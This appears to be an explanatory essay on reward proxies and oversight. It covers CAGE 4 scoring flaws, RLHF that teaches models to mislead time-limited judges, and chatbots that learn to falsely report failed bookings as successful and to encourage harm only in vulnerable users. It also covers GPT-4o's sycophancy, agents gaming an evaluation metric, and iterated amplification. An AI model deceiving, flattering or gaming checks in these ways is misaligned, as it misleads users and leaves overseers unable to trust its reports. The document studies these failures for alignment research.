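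The operator can change the list of servers at any time, which is useful during an attack. But someone still has to know which servers belong on the list, and the operator changes it only after the attacker has done some damage.

### What goes into a CAGE 4 score

A score for network defence can mislead even when everyone uses it. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the simulator researchers use to compare teams of defending agents. They examined KEEP and H-MARL Expert, two defenders that researchers usually compare against because their code and trained agents are public. KEEP came fifth in the original competition, but the four teams above it released neither their code nor their trained agents.

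According to its documentation, CAGE 4 deducts points when simulated users lose work, when they can't reach a service, and when the attacker carries out a disruptive action. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator also deducts a point for every restore, which the documentation's reward tables don't mention. The charge has a large effect on the scores:

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
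| Average score | −187.3 | −136.4 |
| Points lost to the restore charge | 77.5 | 37.2 |
| Charge as a share of the total loss | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Score without the charge | −109.9 | −99.2 |

H-MARL Expert leads by 50.9 points, but 40.3 of those points come from the penalty for restores. Without the penalty, the lead would be 10.6 points, and with a penalty of two points per restore, it would be about 91. These calculations assume the agents' behaviour stays the same, but agents trained under a different penalty would probably restore more or less often.

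Penalizing restores is reasonable. A comment in the simulator's code describes the deduction as a penalty for downtime, and the paper that introduced H-MARL mentions it. But most of the difference in reward arises because H-MARL Expert restores fewer machines, and the simulator's designers happened to set the penalty at one point per restore. Someone who relied on the published reward tables would wrongly conclude that H-MARL Expert is much better at keeping users working and attackers out.

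The simulator also penalises restores that never happen. A restore takes five steps, and if an agent receives another order during that time, the simulator discards it without an error message. If the discarded order was a restore, the team still loses a point. Both defenders normally check whether an agent is busy before giving it an order. When Rice and colleagues turned this check off for H-MARL Expert, the agents carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 test episodes, but the score fell from −136.4 to −282.4.

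Chance also affects the ranking. The evaluation program fixes the random events in the simulated network but not the agents' random choices, so evaluations of the same KEEP agents on the same 100 episodes differed by as much as 14.9 points. That is more than the 10.6-point lead that remains without the charge, and more than the 4.65 points between first and second place in the competition. The organisers published only one average for each entry, so the winner may have beaten the runner-up by luck.

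The choice of attacker also affects how strongly the scores show that one defender is better than another. Rice and colleagues built a more destructive attacker, which spends more of its time disrupting machines it already controls. Against it, KEEP scored −1,116 and H-MARL Expert −843. The restore charge accounts for only about 33 points of that 273-point gap, so H-MARL Expert seems to be the better defender in this setting. Results against the original attacker are much weaker evidence of this, yet the competition and two later studies that rank defenders used only that attacker.

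Fixing a flawed score is difficult once people have published results with it. In 2024 a user reported that the simulator did not penalize restores consistently. The maintainers replied that they would probably leave the code unchanged, because changing it would make it impossible to compare agents after the competition, and that they would update the documentation. Rice and colleagues recommend that researchers report the number of restores alongside the score, so that readers can apply their own penalty.

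### On a real network

Bates and colleagues could reward a clean network because the simulator showed when it was clean. On a real network, the nearest substitute would be an absence of alerts, which is a poor guide. Rice and colleagues tested a record that kept each alert open until a defender dealt with the machine. At any time, about 38 per cent of the machines had an open alert. Only 28.5 per cent of these were compromised, and about half of all compromised machines had no alert. Judged by this record, 71.6 per cent of KEEP's restores were justified, but the attacker was actually present in only 45.6 per cent of restores.

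An agent rewarded for an absence of alerts would learn to clear alerts, including the false ones. If it could also change the monitoring settings, it could increase its reward by making them less sensitive. Attackers try to avoid alerts too, so a skilled intruder would not reduce the agent's reward. This is adversarial Goodhart, and it would be worst with the most skilled attackers, who matter most. Bates and colleagues point out that sparse rewards work partly because every simulated episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. A company that installs a defending agent can't be sure its network is clean.

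A developer could still train the agent in a simulator and use the simulator's records to calculate the reward, as long as the agent sees only what it would see on a real network. The main risk is that real attackers behave differently from simulated ones. Even a small change in timing had a large effect in Yawning Titan. When the attacker sometimes acted twice before the defender could respond, the average number of compromised machines under the sparse positive-negative reward rose from 0.9 to 4.5. Real attackers don't take turns, and they adapt to the defence.

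An organisation could measure part of the ground truth by hiring testers to attack its own network, since it would then know which machines they had compromised. It would also have to count the interruptions to its staff and decide how much each one matters. The tests would cover only the kinds of attack the testers thought of, and an agent trained on them might learn to recognise the testers. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that lets a defender trained by reinforcement learning decide how to respond to attacks on a live network, so there is hardly any evidence on how much of an agent's advantage in simulation would carry over to live networks.

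## Human approval of answers that people cannot check

A simulator can record which machines an attacker controls, but there is no similar record of whether a chatbot's advice was good, so developers ask people to judge it. What people approve can differ from what they want, and the gold-model experiments left out this difference.

### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer by giving each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

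1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

People should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time if A scores 1 point more, and 88 per cent of the time if it scores 2 points more.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a comparison can't show that both answers are bad. The formula also leaves out people's reasons for choosing. Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer a wrong answer because it quotes an invented statistic. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Collecting more comparisons averages out random mistakes but not a mistake that most judges share, so it would only make the estimate of this 0.4-point lead more precise.

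Researchers have built tests for some of these shared mistakes. RM-Bench, covered in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewrites an answer in several styles without changing its meaning, to reveal reward models that favour length or formatting. This works because the researchers know that the content is the same. Mistakes that the researchers might make themselves are much harder to test for.

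Approval is a good training signal when the judge can check the answer. Otherwise it becomes a proxy for correctness. An official with ten minutes to read a 200-page transit plan lacks the time to check it, and one who has never studied traffic models lacks the knowledge. Even a traffic engineer with a month to study the plan can't check how the new transit line will affect the city in 2045.

### Three minutes per answer

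Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a language model on a reward that imitates human approval affects the accuracy of human judges. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could tell when the judges were wrong.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, but the judges had three minutes. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program, and the judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests, 34 on average.

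Wen and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because judges in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. They then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

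| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. Their errors rose by more than their approvals did, which implies that they also rejected more correct answers. In programming, nearly all the extra errors came from approving programs that didn't work.

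The judges put slightly more effort into checking the programs written after training, spending 558 seconds rather than 540 and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges had to rely on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

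### Stories cut short

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and concluded that much of the reported effect probably came from mistakes in the setup. During training, the program cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. With two options to choose from, the language model's accuracy was about 52 per cent before training and 50 per cent after, both close to chance. When the critics ran this setup, the trained model picked the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

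They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could read the whole story and reason before answering. They also gave the reward model the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but again left out part of the story, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent instead of falling as it had in the original setup.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that popular training software often cuts inputs short, and that hiding the story imitates people who have no time to check it. This defence is weak as a description of ordinary practice. A developer who noticed that a model was not receiving the text it was answering questions about would fix this, and a judge who has three minutes with the passage still has more information than a reward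 model that never receives it.

The critique by Chandna and colleagues also has gaps. They did not repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's wrong answers were more or less convincing. They reran only one of the three cases. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

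The two studies suggest that training on approval improves accuracy when the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it. If neither can, training can only make the model more persuasive. Most developers can avoid that situation in a reading task. But for tasks beyond human scale, the judge has no equivalent of the story, and fixing the code won't provide one.

### Thumbs up from users

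The critics accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They think the danger is clearer when the feedback comes from users than when it comes from paid judges. Carroll had already helped to study feedback from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

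In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. Chatbots in the other two settings learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, when this led to better ratings. The chatbots learned to do these things within a few rounds of training.

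These results don't show how often real users would cause such behaviour, because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward it. In a more informative experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users in a therapy-like setting were designed to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background did not describe them as gullible. Someone who checked 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with those users.

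Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not detect this harm, as the chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same on them as before training. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

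### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a version of this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

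The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests and a small A/B test had both given good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the results it had. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery, a test like this will favour a flattering model for the same reason that training did. To reveal a fault in the training signal, a check needs to use different evidence from that signal.

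The new reward's effect in this episode is hard to isolate because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how the model behaved without the new reward. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' doubts block a release even when its metrics look good. Researchers now have benchmarks and automated tools for measuring sycophancy, according to *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. These tests would probably catch a model that flatters everyone but might miss one that flatters only a few people.

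### A student better than its teacher

A capable model won't necessarily copy its judges' mistakes. It may have learned what a sound argument or a working program looks like from the text it was trained on, in which case flawed labels might be enough to tell it which of its abilities to use. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with small language models in the role of the human judges:

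1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a much larger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see what it can achieve with good labels.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered,

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 0.6 of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

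| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | With the most helpful extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 0.5 for the largest students, but about 0.25 with the smallest teacher | Nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Higher, especially for larger students |
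| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

For the language questions, the extra method rewarded the student for confident predictions even when they contradicted the teacher. For chess, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one.

A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than the correct pattern. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes theorems that make this more precise. In the simplest version, which assumes squared error and a set of possible students that is convex and includes the correct answer,

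student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. But a student that can reproduce its teacher exactly has no disagreement with it, so improvement isn't guaranteed. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data, as it learned to copy the teacher's errors.

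The results were worst for predicting which answer people prefer, the task that matters most here because it is what a reward model does. Training the student first on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised the recovered share by 0.1 to 0.2. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought the share to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that moment required correct labels. Burns and colleagues could not explain why this task was so much harder than the language questions.

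They also measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences, and did not use it to train a language model. Accurate predictions do not guarantee that training with a reward model will improve a language model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that training with a reward model near the top of a leading accuracy benchmark improved a language model on some tests of following instructions and made it worse on others.

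Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, the larger students in their experiments copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, possibly because a small model's errors are hard for another model to imitate, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including people's mistakes. Second, the students were trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included questions much like those in the tests, but a superhuman model's most useful knowledge might not appear in any text people have written.

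Another difference is that each teacher had trained on correct answers, whereas an official who rates transit plans has never had a long list of plans and their outcomes to learn from.

### Better students, and no labels at all

Later work has improved on these results, at least where researchers could check the answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a system that skips the teacher's labels when they seem likely to do harm. On three of OpenAI's sets of language questions, the system did better than methods that always use the labels.

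*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model without a teacher. The model trains on labels it generates itself, chosen so that they all seem to reflect a single concept. The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as a counterpart trained on the human labels Anthropic uses for its products. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

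The concept that makes the labels consistent may not be truth. On economic policy, for example, a model could sort claims consistently by whether the political left would agree with them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods like this on data with a prominent feature other than truth, and all of them did worse. The methods were also often overconfident on questions of value. Combining several predictors helped against some of these features but did not solve the problem. Without correct labels, a developer might not notice any of these failures.

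Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in training a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a much smaller one. Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

That result deserves some suspicion. The Claude agents could submit their attempts to an evaluation server, so they were optimising the recovered gap itself, and Anthropic reports that they found unexpected ways to game it. The news site The Decoder headlined its article *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task and then the results vanished in production*. Calculating the gap also requires correct answers, so this kind of search can't be run directly on a task that nobody can grade.

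### An adviser rated by officials or voters

Suppose a government trains an AI adviser on officials' ratings of its briefings. Officials can check whether a briefing answers their question and whether its sums add up, so training should improve both. They can't check its claim that a fuel tax will cut traffic by a tenth within eight years. If they rate confident forecasts above honest ranges, the adviser will learn to sound confident. It will also learn to avoid the errors officials look for, as the programs in Wen and colleagues' study did. A briefing without obvious errors is then weaker evidence of a good policy than it was before training.

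An adviser that knows who is reading could also learn that one minister likes plans that create jobs and another dislikes anything that resembles a tax, and describe the same plan differently to each. Williams and colleagues point out that paid judges are harder to exploit individually because the model usually knows nothing about them. A government could hide the raters' names and parties during training, but the adviser would still need to know what the government wants to give useful advice.

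Asking voters instead of officials would average out individual mistakes, but not a mistake that most voters share, such as giving too little weight to harms that come after the next election. Voters would also be judging forecasts, whereas the players in DeepMind's redistribution game judged policies they had experienced.

The adviser may well know more economics than the people rating it, and the weak-to-strong results give some hope that it would use that knowledge despite their mistakes. However, those results give the least hope for predicting human preferences, and nobody could measure how much of the gap the adviser had recovered. There is no agreed answer to whether a fuel tax is fair to rural drivers, so there is no ceiling to compare the adviser with.

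Critics that point out errors could supply some of the knowledge raters lack, and simulated hindsight could show raters the likely consequences. A government could also measure how easily its raters are misled, as Wen and colleagues did. It could mix in briefings on old, obscure decisions whose results are known but which the raters don't remember, and count how often they approve the bad ones before and after the adviser's training. If they approve bad decisions more often after the training, the adviser has become better at persuading them of bad policies, regardless of its average rating.

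## Breaking a transit design into questions people can judge

An official who can't judge a 200-page transit plan can still answer smaller questions about it, such as whether a cost estimate is based on comparable projects. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed for tasks beyond human scale, is meant to build a training signal for the whole plan from the answers to such questions.

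Ought, a research organisation, calls this way of dividing up thinking factored cognition and has tested it on people. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can hand pieces of it to 100 assistants. Each is as capable as you and also gets 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get the answer at once. If every assistant has another 100 assistants, the group does about 2,500 hours of work, more than a full-time year, although nobody spends more than 15 minutes and most contributors never learn the overall question.

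No city could staff such a group. Iterated amplification uses copies of an AI model as the assistants, then trains the model to give the group's answer on its own.

### The training loop

Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person receives a question and puts a sub-question to a copy of the current model. After reading the reply, the person asks another, up to a fixed number, and then answers the original question.
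2. A second model, the human predictor, learns from records of these sessions to do the person's part, which is choosing the sub-questions and combining the replies.
3. The human predictor and copies of the main model answer many more questions without the person.
4. The main model learns to give the group's answers directly, in one step.

At first the model's replies are random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those. The person can then use its replies to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next. As long as a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, the model has something better than itself to imitate.

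The human predictor saves people's time. Showing how to split a question takes less work than answering it from scratch, so the predictor should need far fewer examples than a model trained on complete answers. But it has to keep learning throughout training, because the replies it responds to change as the main model improves.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, learned in a similar loop. It searched through possible moves to find better ones than its neural network could find alone, and the network learned to copy the search. But the rules of Go determine who won, while iterated amplification has no score or record of outcomes. Only the person's choices about what to ask and how much weight to give each reply define a good answer, so the method needs a person and might avoid an explicit proxy.

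### Where the value judgments enter

Christiano and colleagues work through a comparison of two transit designs. The person first asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The first two questions split into 17 smaller ones. The table groups most of these and adds the value judgments they involve.

| Sub-question | Facts to estimate | Values to settle |
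|---|---|---|
| Whom does each design serve well or badly? | Routes, reliability and fares for each group of riders | How far one group's gain makes up for another's loss |
| How many people will use it? | Present use, trends, capacity at bottlenecks | Hardly any |
| What will it cost to build and maintain? | Costs of comparable projects, and how this one differs | Hardly any |
| What are the costs other than money? | Effects on the landscape, disruption, social consequences | What a view or a quiet street is worth |
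| How do costs now compare with costs later? | Interest rates, returns on other uses of the money | How much the city cares about the future |
| What could go wrong? | Possible failures and their likelihood | Which risks are acceptable |

Changing just one of these choices can reverse the verdict, even when the facts stay the same. Suppose design A costs €1,000 million to build and €20 million a year to maintain, and design B costs €1,200 million and €5 million a year. If the city counts future costs in full, B is cheaper over 30 years, at €1,350 million against €1,600 million. If it discounts future costs by 8 per cent a year, A is cheaper, at about €1,225 million against €1,256 million.

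Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn these value judgments from the way people combine answers, while it learns to forecast ridership. The designers of the simulated tax planner had to write their whole objective as a formula before training began, and the formula turned out to ignore the richest worker's coins. Iterated amplification doesn't require anyone to write a formula, but the model learns the values of whoever took part in the sessions. If one official counts future costs in full and another discounts them steeply, the human predictor may learn a mixture that neither would defend.

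OpenAI gives a shorter example from network security. A person could split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The interactions are the hard part, because an intruder who steals a password from a server and uses it to log in to a router may look harmless to anyone who checks only the server or only the router. A network of 100 machines has 4,950 pairs, and some attacks involve more than two machines, so somebody has to guess which combinations to ask about.

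### Five puzzles and no people

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles with known answers. A short program took the person's place and split each question in a fixed way:

| Puzzle | How the program splits it | Requests to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after k identical shuffles? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Ask for the values of those variables, then combine them | 6,000 |
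| Which label belongs to this item's group? | Find an item closer to the label, then ask about that one | 20,000 |
| How far apart are two points in a one-way network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| What is the sum of all entries that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

In the shuffling puzzle, the program can work out the result of two or three shuffles by looking up single ones. Once the model has learned those, the program can use the model to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

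The model learned all five puzzles in at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers. The ordinary model trained on tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed no more than 24,000 requests to the program. Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because the group had to produce each answer before the model could learn from it. Producing an answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each of the two models, but training then used each answer about ten times.

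The saving in examples is the most useful result, because a person's time would be the scarcest resource in a real application. The saving would probably be smaller in such an application. Splitting a shuffle in half follows one simple rule, but learning how people break down a transit plan would need many more examples and a capable language model, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

OpenAI's experiments also involved no people, so they did not test whether people can split real tasks usefully. (OpenAI later used people in its work on summarising books.) Every puzzle in the experiments had a correct split and a correct answer, and involved no value judgements. The researchers could also draw practice questions from a set that already covered all the sub-questions. For a transit model, someone would have to make sure that training included questions about interest rates and bottlenecks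 as well as transit designs.

### People who see one piece each

The method works only if a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small and the work slow. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, the model can still learn from the better result. They also compare the copies with human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests.

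But people in an organisation usually know what the project is. From September to November 2018, Ought tested what happens when contributors have very little time to find out. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the experiment. 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems ten minutes at a time, each taking over notes and code from the previous programmer without having seen any of the work before. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four.

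Working alone, one of the players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and so might have solved at least 32 in 48 hours. That comparison is unfair to the relay, because only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and Goldhaber and Evans say they did not rigorously compare the relay with the usual way of working. The failures are more informative than the total. One chain of 41 people never found a one-line bug, because ten minutes was too short to understand the program well enough. A participant recalled sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading what others had tried. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

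Ought's next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), split each argument into separate steps from the start. One person read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. That person supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second reader added opposing quotations. Judges who had not read the review then each rated single steps of the argument. A claim passed only if every step seemed sound.

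| What the judges rated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations | 69% |

The results are in the hoped-for direction but are weak evidence. There were only 49 complete arguments, so each one changes accuracy by about two percentage points, and Ought says the results don't show a real difference between the last two rows. The researchers also chose each row's rule for combining ratings after collecting the ratings. The rule behind the 69 per cent in effect rejects a claim if almost any judge gave any step less than a 23 per cent chance of being right. Under a more ordinary rule, which requires a median rating of at least 75 per cent, accuracy falls to 55 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average leaned towards believing claims, including false ones.

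Many of the mistakes came from missing evidence, which is hard to notice in a single step. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. Judges accepted the argument, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second reader could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations. An argument for a tram line could similarly show that the line serves a poor district and that many people will ride it, without showing that the riders come from that district.

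True claims failed for a related reason. A reviewer may convey that a film is good over a whole paragraph without saying so in any one sentence, so short quotations lose the evidence. Splitting a question works better when the answer depends on separate facts than when it depends on how a lot of small details fit together.

Neither experiment rules out that the method could work with much larger groups. The arguments averaged about four steps, whereas the method's supporters hope it will work by combining thousands of contributions. The participants were also new to the work and might have improved with practice.

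### Twenty answers that all have to be right

The more subanswers a verdict depends on, the more chances there are for error. Suppose a verdict depends on twenty subanswers, each 95 per cent reliable. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. Asking each subquestion three times and taking the majority answer raises the reliability of each subanswer to 99.3 per cent, and the chance that all twenty are right to 86 per cent.

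That improvement depends on the copies making independent errors, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every copy gives the same wrong answer on 4 per cent of the sub-questions, the remaining errors are independent, and each copy is still right 95 per cent of the time. Taking the majority answer of three copies now raises the chance of getting all twenty answers right only from 36 to 44 per cent, and asking more copies would hardly help.

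A transit comparison tolerates small errors better than this calculation does, because a slightly wrong maintenance estimate doesn't necessarily change the verdict. Shared errors are the main danger here too. If each of twenty cost estimates is typically off by €10 million and the errors are independent, some cancel and the total is typically off by about €45 million. If the copies all make their estimates €10 million too low, the total is off by €200 million.

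Splitting problems into steps helped early language models, but errors accumulated across the steps. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. At the simplest level, GPT-3 got 66 per cent right when it worked step by step and 15 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17 and 2 per cent.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) eliminated accumulated error on a much longer task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave every move to a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, which received the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move,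 they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead. Suppose p is 99 per cent. Without voting, the first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average. With a lead of three votes, the chance of finishing all the moves without an error is about 34 per cent. With a lead of four it is about 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks stay affordable as long as each call handles a single step. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than 99 per cent, and a lead of three was enough for a perfect solution.

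Even on such uniform steps, the errors were not fully independent. In a preliminary test that ran 10,000 random moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full task, the model got more moves wrong twice in a row than independent errors would produce, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced these shared errors, apparently because such answers were signs that the model had become confused.

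Voting also makes things worse if the most common answer is wrong. If 60 per cent of answers to a sub-question contain the same mistake, that mistake reaches a three-vote lead first 77 per cent of the time, and requiring a longer lead makes it more likely to win. A wrong Hanoi move is a slip in following instructions, but on a question like how a new line will affect rents, the copies may share a plausible false belief.

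The biggest difference from a transit plan is that Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a known procedure to carry out, and deliberately left aside whether it could have devised one. Nobody has a procedure that, if followed correctly, produces a good transit system. They do report promising preliminary results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which the model also decides how to split up the problem.

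### Goodhart's law among the sub-questions

Suppose a city trains a model this way and uses its verdicts to choose the best of 1,000 transit designs. The sub-questions then become a proxy for quality, so a design can win because it is good or because no sub-question covers its flaws. The pandemic agent ignored political consequences because its reward omitted them, and a search over designs would likewise ignore noise at night if no sub-question covered it. The instruction to look for possible problems is meant to catch such omissions, but it works only if the model identifies the problem and describes it well enough for the person to take it seriously.

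Training can introduce a second proxy. In the puzzle experiments, the model learned to predict the group's answer and had no reward to maximise. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications will instead turn the group's judgments into a reward. A copy that estimates construction costs would then earn the most reward by giving the estimate the group rates highest. It might learn to cite three comparable projects that all happened to be cheap. The judges in Ought's experiment often failed to notice missing evidence, even though the arguments didn't come from a model trained to exploit that weakness.

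Christiano answers that the overseer should always be more capable than the model it oversees. A person checks the work of a single copy of the model with the help of several copies and some access to the model's reasoning, so the single copy should find it hard to deceive them. Critics reply that training can produce misleading work even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Training tries many variations and reinforces those that score well. If a way of presenting costs happens to lead the overseer into a mistake, training will favour it, and the overseer will find no intention to mislead in the model's reasoning. The overseer could refuse to approve anything it doesn't fully understand, but some good decisions work for reasons that are very hard to explain, and a model that can't make them will lose out to less cautious competitors.

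Imitation without a reward avoids much of this, but critics doubt that the imitation can be good enough. A model that people can't tell apart from a real official might still differ in ways they don't notice, and those differences matter most. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible, and says he relies on good oversight and on methods for finding situations where a model would behave badly. He has conceded that if either proved impossible, he would largely lose hope in the approach.

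A deeper disagreement is whether good intentions in the parts carry over to the whole. Critics ask how people who each work for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic could together invent an advanced method that depends on calculus. The group could follow rules that produce the method, as a clerk can follow rules for answering letters in a language he doesn't read. But then nobody in the group would understand the result or be able to tell whether it served a good purpose. Likewise, a transit model built from thousands of small answers might recommend a design for reasons no participant could assess.

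Christiano accepts that well-meaning parts can add up to a harmful whole. He argues that the harm comes from particular pressures in training, and that developers can try to combine weak, harmless models without adding such pressures. He also expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers even if each had little time. He thinks the dispute is mostly about how far thinking can be divided up, and he proposed settling it by experiment, using simple tasks on which the two sides expect different results.

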